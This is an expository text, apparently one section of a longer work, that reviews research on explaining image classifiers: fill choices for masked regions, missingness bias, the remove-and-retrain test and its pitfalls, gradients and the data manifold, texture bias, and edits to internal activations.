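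Each common way to fill a masked region has a drawback. Using black assumes that an input of zero is neutral, which has little justification when the rest of the image remains. Grey, usually the average colour of the training images, leaves a flat shape with sharp edges. Random noise adds a texture that photographs rarely contain. Blur avoids hard edges but keeps the region's rough colours and shapes, so it may leave some of the evidence in place.

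Chang, Creager and colleagues (2018), in *Explaining Image Classifiers by Counterfactual Generation*, used a generative model to fill removed parts of an image with plausible content. Their method searches for the smallest region that keeps the label's score high when the generator fills in the rest of the image. They also tried searching for the smallest region whose replacement sharply lowers the score, but this produced more stray marks. They suspect that this second search is too easy to satisfy, because many odd patterns can raise the score of one of the 999 other labels.

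In a test that hid random pixels in 1,000 photographs, the network gave the correct label a higher probability with painted fillings than with grey, blur or noise. A second test compared six fillings on 50,000 photographs using two measures, both of which are better when lower. The localisation error is the share of maps that don't match a box people drew around the object. The saliency metric is lower when the network can still recognise the object from a small box.

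| Filling | Localisation error | Saliency metric |
|---|---|---|
| Average colour of the training images | 53.1% | 0.836 |
| Blur | 51.6% | 0.766 |
| Random noise | 50.8% | 0.728 |
| Average of the surrounding pixels | 46.7% | 0.543 |
| Variational autoencoder | 50.2% | 0.433 |
| Generative adversarial network (GAN) | 57.0% | −0.021 |

The GAN, which produces the most realistic fillings, came first on one measure and last on the other. Chang and colleagues argue that the boxes are a poor standard because their maps highlight small areas that matter to the network, which can lie outside the object. In a photograph of a tench, for example, the map highlights the net around the fish. This is reasonable, since a network may well have learned to associate nets with tench. A fixed box in the middle of the image had an error of 46.9 per cent, lower than five of the six fillings, so the measure provides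 little evidence about any network.

Filling hidden regions with realistic content can also mislead. Suppose a network recognises cows mainly by the grass around them. If an analyst hides the grass, the generator paints grass again because the rest of the image shows a cow. The network's score stays the same, so the analyst would conclude that the grass doesn't matter. The generator can also paint badly, and Chang and colleagues accept that its quality limits the quality of the explanation. Image generators have become much better since 2018, which reduces bad painting but makes the grass problem worse, because a better generator restores the grass more reliably.

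### Missing patches in two kinds of network

In *Missingness Bias in Model Debugging*, Jain, Salman and colleagues (2022) measured how strongly networks react to the filling itself when it replaces part of an image. They used ResNet-50, a convolutional network, which slides small filters across the image and therefore needs a value at every position. They blacked out patches of 16 by 16 pixels in photographs from ImageNet, a standard collection with 1,000 labels.

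ResNet-50's prediction for a photograph of a flatworm changed to "crossword puzzle", "jigsaw puzzle" or "cliff dwelling", depending on which patches were blacked out, even when the patches covered the least relevant parts. With half of each image blacked out at random, its predictions across the data set shifted towards a few labels such as maze, crossword puzzle and carton. Once a quarter of the image was black, most of its predictions had little to do with the original label. A grid of black squares looks something like a crossword, so "crossword puzzle" was a sensible label for the masked image, but the analyst wanted to explain how the network classified the original photograph.

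Vision transformers offer another way to remove a patch. They cut the image into patches and turn each into a token, a list of numbers that encodes the patch and its position. An analyst can delete some tokens and run the network on the rest, without filling the gap. With tokens deleted, a small vision transformer mostly kept its original answer or switched to a related one, such as "sea slug" for the flatworm.

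Jain and colleagues then computed LIME explanations with eight filling colours and compared the top-ranked regions for each of the 28 pairs of colours. For ResNet-50, these regions matched barely more often than random ones would. The transformer's matched perfectly, but this was guaranteed because deleting a token involves no colour. They got a stronger result by removing the regions an explanation ranked highest and counting how often the model's answer changed. ResNet-50's own explanation did no better than a random one. The transformer's answer changed fastest when the regions were chosen by its own explanation, ahead of one from an otherwise identical network trained from a different random start.

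The main comparison changes both the network and the method of removal, so it doesn't show that transformers are immune to black patches. An auditor also has to explain whichever network is in use. Jain and colleagues reduced the problem in ResNet-50 by hiding half the patches during training, but this helps an auditor only if the owner deploys the retrained network.

### Fill sensitivity in factory inspection

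The choice of filling still changes results. Jia, Zhao and Li (2026), in *Architecture-Aware Explanation Auditing for Industrial Visual Inspection*, studied networks that classify silicon wafer maps by defect pattern. They paired each of four networks with an explanation method suited to its design. For three, they used Grad-CAM, which builds a heat map from gradients at a late layer. For the vision transformer, ViT-Tiny, they used attention rollout, which traces how information passes between image patches.

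To score a heat map, they removed pixels in order of importance and averaged the probability of the network's original answer along the way. A low average means the probability fell quickly, so the heat map had found pixels that the network needed. They removed pixels either by setting them to zero or by blurring them.

| Network | Average probability, zero | Average probability, blur |
|---|---|---|
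| ViT-Tiny | 0.221 | 0.693 |
| Swin-Tiny | 0.440 | 0.700 |
| ResNet18 with attention modules | 0.486 | 0.559 |
| DenseNet121 | 0.544 | 0.681 |

ViT-Tiny's heat maps were clearly the best when pixels were replaced with zeros, but they fell to third with blur, and ResNet18's came first. Jia and colleagues prefer zeros for wafers because zero represents background with no chip, so it deletes a defect completely. Blurring a small cluster of faulty chips may leave enough of it for the network to recognise. That is a good reason to prefer zeros when the aim is to remove evidence, even though no real wafer has holes in the middle. The blur test used 198 wafer maps and one trained version of each network, so small differences in its results mean little, but the change in ViT-Tiny's result is far too large to ignore.

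RISE, which treats the network as a black box, seemed to do better still. It hides random parts of the image thousands of times and gives credit to the parts that were visible when the network was confident. Its averages on the wafer maps ranged from 0.091 to 0.130. However, the test suited RISE because both remove pixels by setting them to zero. On colour photographs of manufactured products, RISE scored worse than Grad-CAM for all three networks that used Grad-CAM.

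Those photographs come with outlines of the true defects. ViT-Tiny's heat maps overlapped these outlines more than any other network's Grad-CAM maps did, but they had the worst removal score of the four, 0.770. An inspector might trust a heat map because it marks the scratch, even though removing the marked pixels barely changes the network's answer. Jia and colleagues conclude that a faithfulness score is a property of the network, explanation method and filling combined. An auditor should therefore name the filling used and report results for at least two. One should copy something that could happen in use, such as dirt on the lens or a dead strip on the sensor, because the network's reaction to it is then part of the system's behaviour.

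### Remove and retrain

Hooker, Erhan and colleagues (2018), in *A Benchmark for Interpretability Methods in Deep Neural Networks*, proposed a way to test heat maps without confusing lost evidence with a reaction to the filling. (Sara Hooker, who led this work, isn't the Hooker of Hooker and Mentch.) Their test, ROAR, stands for "remove and retrain":

1. Compute a heat map for every training and test image.
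2. Replace the highest-ranked pixels, for example the top 30 per cent, with the average colour.
3. Train a new network from scratch on the altered training images.
4. Measure its accuracy on the altered test images. A larger fall means a better heat map.

Retraining a network on images with greyed-out pixels makes it much more accurate on such images. ResNet-50 correctly classified 76.68 per cent of unaltered ImageNet photographs. Greying out 90 per cent of the pixels at random cut the original network's accuracy to 0.5 per cent, but a retrained network reached 63.53 per cent. Most of the information needed to classify the photographs had therefore survived, and the original network failed mostly because the input was unlike its training data.

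Hooker and colleagues applied the test to 18 versions of gradient-based methods on three data sets. Plain gradients, integrated gradients (which add up gradients along a path from a black image to the photograph) and guided backpropagation all did worse than ranking the pixels at random. Only two kinds of method clearly beat the random ranking: SmoothGrad-Squared, which averages the squares of gradients from noisy copies of the image, and VarGrad, which takes the variance of those gradients.

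The main objection to retraining is that the heat map explains the original network, not the retrained one. Hooker and colleagues acknowledge this, but argue that if accuracy falls after retraining, the removed pixels were very likely informative to the original network too. If accuracy doesn't fall, the original network may not have used the removed pixels, or the remaining pixels may carry the same information.

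A small example shows how far the two networks can differ. Let z be the signal to predict and e an unwanted disturbance, and let the features be

x₁ = z + e

x₂ = e

x₃ = z + 2e

Suppose the deployed model is f = x₁ − x₂, which equals z. x₂ carries no information about z, but the model needs it to cancel the disturbance. If an analyst removes x₂ and keeps the model, the output becomes z + e. If the analyst retrains without x₂, the new model can use 2x₁ − x₃, which also equals z, so accuracy doesn't fall. ROAR would rate x₂ as unimportant, although the deployed model gives it as much weight as x₁.

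In the artificial data that Hooker and colleagues used to validate ROAR, all 16 features share a disturbance, and only four contain the signal. When the researchers removed the other 12 features first, a linear model's accuracy fell quickly if they didn't retrain it, but didn't fall if they did. A least-squares model fitted to such data will generally put weight on the 12 features to cancel the disturbance, so removing them takes away something the model uses. The researchers treat the drop without retraining as an error, but it correctly reflects the model's use of those features. ROAR, which retrains the model, correctly shows which features contain the signal.

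Song, Cha and Seo, in *On Pitfalls of RemOve-And-Retrain* (2023; workshop version 2026), found another problem with ROAR. Blurring a heat map before running the test usually improves its score, even though blurring uses only the map and so can't add information about the network. Blurring improved the score in 76 of 81 comparisons, and a filter that spreads each local maximum over its neighbours improved it in 74. On ROAD, a later variant of the test, the figures were 78 and 76.

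They also give an example with two pixels, each 0 or 1 at random, where the label equals the first pixel. Half of the heat maps rank the first pixel higher and half rank the second higher, depending on which pixel the model supposedly uses. After the top pixel in each map is removed, a retrained model can be right 75 per cent of the time. If every map were replaced with one that ranks the first pixel higher, the maps would contain no information about the model, but the retrained model's accuracy would fall to 50 per cent, and ROAR would count the new maps as better.

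For photographs, the cause seems to be the shape of the removed area. On a data set of bird species, Song and colleagues removed half of each image at random. The retrained network was right 71 per cent of the time when they removed scattered pixels, and 28 per cent when they removed one rectangle. A network can guess scattered missing pixels from their neighbours, but not a whole missing part such as the head. Blurred heat maps remove larger patches, which improves their ROAR scores. This may also partly explain the success of SmoothGrad-Squared and VarGrad, which Hooker and colleagues noticed tend to remove whole objects. A good ROAR score should therefore count as evidence for a heat map only if the map also beats random patches of similar size and shape.

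### Gradients that point off the manifold

Some explanation methods, such as the gradient, don't remove any part of the image, so they don't need to fill anything in. The gradient measures how fast the score would change if each pixel became slightly brighter. These small changes may still produce images that no camera could record. Gradient maps often look like random specks.

Bordt, Upadhyay and colleagues, in *The Manifold Hypothesis for Gradient-Based Explanations*, propose that a map looks meaningful to people to the extent that it points along the manifold. At any image on the manifold, some small changes lead to other realistic images, such as a slightly thicker stroke. Together these directions make up the tangent space. The researchers split each map into a part inside the tangent space and a part at right angles to it, and calculated

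fraction = (length of the part in the tangent space) / (length of the whole map)

To know the tangent space exactly, they generated digits of 32 by 32 pixels from 10 hidden numbers. A random map would have a fraction of about √(10/1024) ≈ 0.1 in the tangent space. The gradients of an ordinary network averaged 0.31, and multiplying each gradient by the pixel's brightness raised this to 0.40. Adversarial training, in which the network learns from images altered slightly to fool it, raised the fraction for plain gradients to 0.68.

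People preferred explanations that followed the manifold more closely. When participants compared the two parts of a digit's map, they chose the part in the tangent space all 580 times. For small colour photographs, they favoured, by 217 choices to 36, the method with the higher average fraction of its map in the tangent space when asked which better highlighted the object.

Looking meaningful is different from being true to the model, and the two identical features from the example by Janzing and colleagues show why. All real cases have x₁ = x₂, so the manifold is a diagonal line. Compare three models that agree on every real case:

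| Model | Gradient | Part along the manifold | Fraction |
|---|---|---|---|
| x₁ | (1, 0) | (½, ½) | 0.71 |
| x₂ | (0, 1) | (½, ½) | 0.71 |
| x₁ + 10(x₁ − x₂) | (11, −10) | (½, ½) | 0.05 |

The part along the manifold is the same for all three models, as are their conditional Shapley values. It correctly describes how the output changes from one real case to another. But an auditor can't use it to find out which feature a model uses, or to discover that the third model's output jumps by 2.1 if x₁ rises by 0.1 and x₂ falls by 0.1. She can see that sensitivity in the other part, which people find meaningless.

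Evidence from real networks supports this. *Do Input Gradients Highlight Discriminative Features?*, by Shah, Jain and Netrapalli, cites tests in which researchers scrambled a network's weights or its training labels. Maps from integrated gradients and from gradients multiplied by brightness hardly changed, but plain gradient maps did. Bordt and colleagues found that the two methods whose maps hardly changed also follow the manifold more closely than plain gradients do. If a map hardly changes when the network's knowledge is destroyed, much of its appearance comes from the photograph.

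Plain gradients can also mislead. Shah and colleagues built images from two blocks, one with a digit that determines the label and one with a fixed pattern that carries no information, and placed the digit at the top or bottom at random. The gradients of ordinary networks highlighted both blocks, while those of adversarially trained networks highlighted only the digit. The researchers attribute the problem to the images in the data set that have the digit where this one has the pattern. The gradient still correctly describes how the score would respond to small changes in the pattern, but it is a poor guide to which part of this image identifies the digit.

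Adversarial training produces gradients that are better on both counts, but it changes the network. An owner could choose an adversarially trained network partly because its gradients are easier to use. An auditor can't use that network's gradient maps to explain an ordinary network, because the two respond differently to small changes in the image. Bordt and colleagues don't claim that the gradients of existing models explain those models well.

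### Unnatural images that show what a network learned

A photograph of a cat has both a cat's outline and a cat's fur, so a network that recognises outlines and one that recognises fur will give the same answer. As with the lender's two income figures, it is hard to tell the two networks apart from an explanation that uses only realistic images. *ImageNet-trained CNNs are biased towards texture* (Geirhos, Rubisch and colleagues, 2018) describes a test that distinguishes them with images that combine the shape of one animal with the texture of another.

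"ImageNet-trained CNNs are biased towards texture" reports how an ordinary ResNet-50 classified an image combining a cat's shape with an elephant's skin. The network's top three answers were Indian elephant (63.9 per cent), indri, a kind of lemur (26.4 per cent), and black swan (9.6 per cent), leaving at most about 0.1 per cent for all kinds of cat combined. A close-up of elephant skin alone got 81.4 per cent for Indian elephant, so adding the cat's shape reduced the network's confidence but did not lead it to predict a cat. People shown such images mostly go by the shape. The same type of network learned to rely on shape when it was trained on pictures with altered textures.

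*Signal Strength and Noise Drive Feature Preference in CNN Image Classifiers* (2022) raises a serious criticism of how far this result extends: the test images seem to contain much more texture than shape, partly because the texture also covers the background. As the background changed from white to the original texture, the network's preference for texture rose linearly. It also rose with object size. Doubling an object's width and height doubles the length of its outline but quadruples its area, so a large object has relatively more texture.

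The criticism weakens the claim that networks prefer texture in general, since the preference depends on how much of each cue an image contains. It does not undermine the narrower finding that this network could classify an image containing a cat's complete outline as "elephant". That finding describes networks from 2018, so an auditor should repeat the test on the classifier being audited, using several object sizes and both plain and textured backgrounds.

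To test whether a network relies on an object's surroundings, an auditor can cut the object out and paste it into another scene. The editing leaves marks that may also affect the network's predictions, so the auditor needs to paste the object into a new background of the usual kind for comparison. Suppose a network recognises 95 per cent of cows in the original photographs, 90 per cent when they are pasted into different fields, and 60 per cent when they are pasted onto beaches. The pasting explains about 5 points of the fall and the change of scene about 30. A cow on a beach is unlikely but possible, so the result also predicts how the system would behave if used near the sea. The test with the elephant-skinned cat is useful only for what it reveals about the network, because it doesn't correspond to a case the system would meet in use.

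### Edits to a network's internal activations

The same objection applies to editing a network's activations, the numbers its layers pass to one another. Researchers may set an activation to zero, or replace it with its value from another image, and use the change in the output to measure what that activation does. Suppose two activations, a and b, are equal for every real image, and a later part of the network computes max(0, a − b − 1). This part always returns 0 for real images. If a and b are both 3 and a researcher sets b to 0, it returns 2 and may change the label, so the researcher credits b with an effect through a part of the network that real images never activate. Each value can be common on its own, so checking that each activation stays within its usual range isn't enough. Someone explaining an ordinary prediction should change a and b together, or copy both from the same real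 image, and see whether the effect remains. An engineer worried about manipulated images has reason to keep the original edit as well, because an attacker might find an image that activates the unused part.
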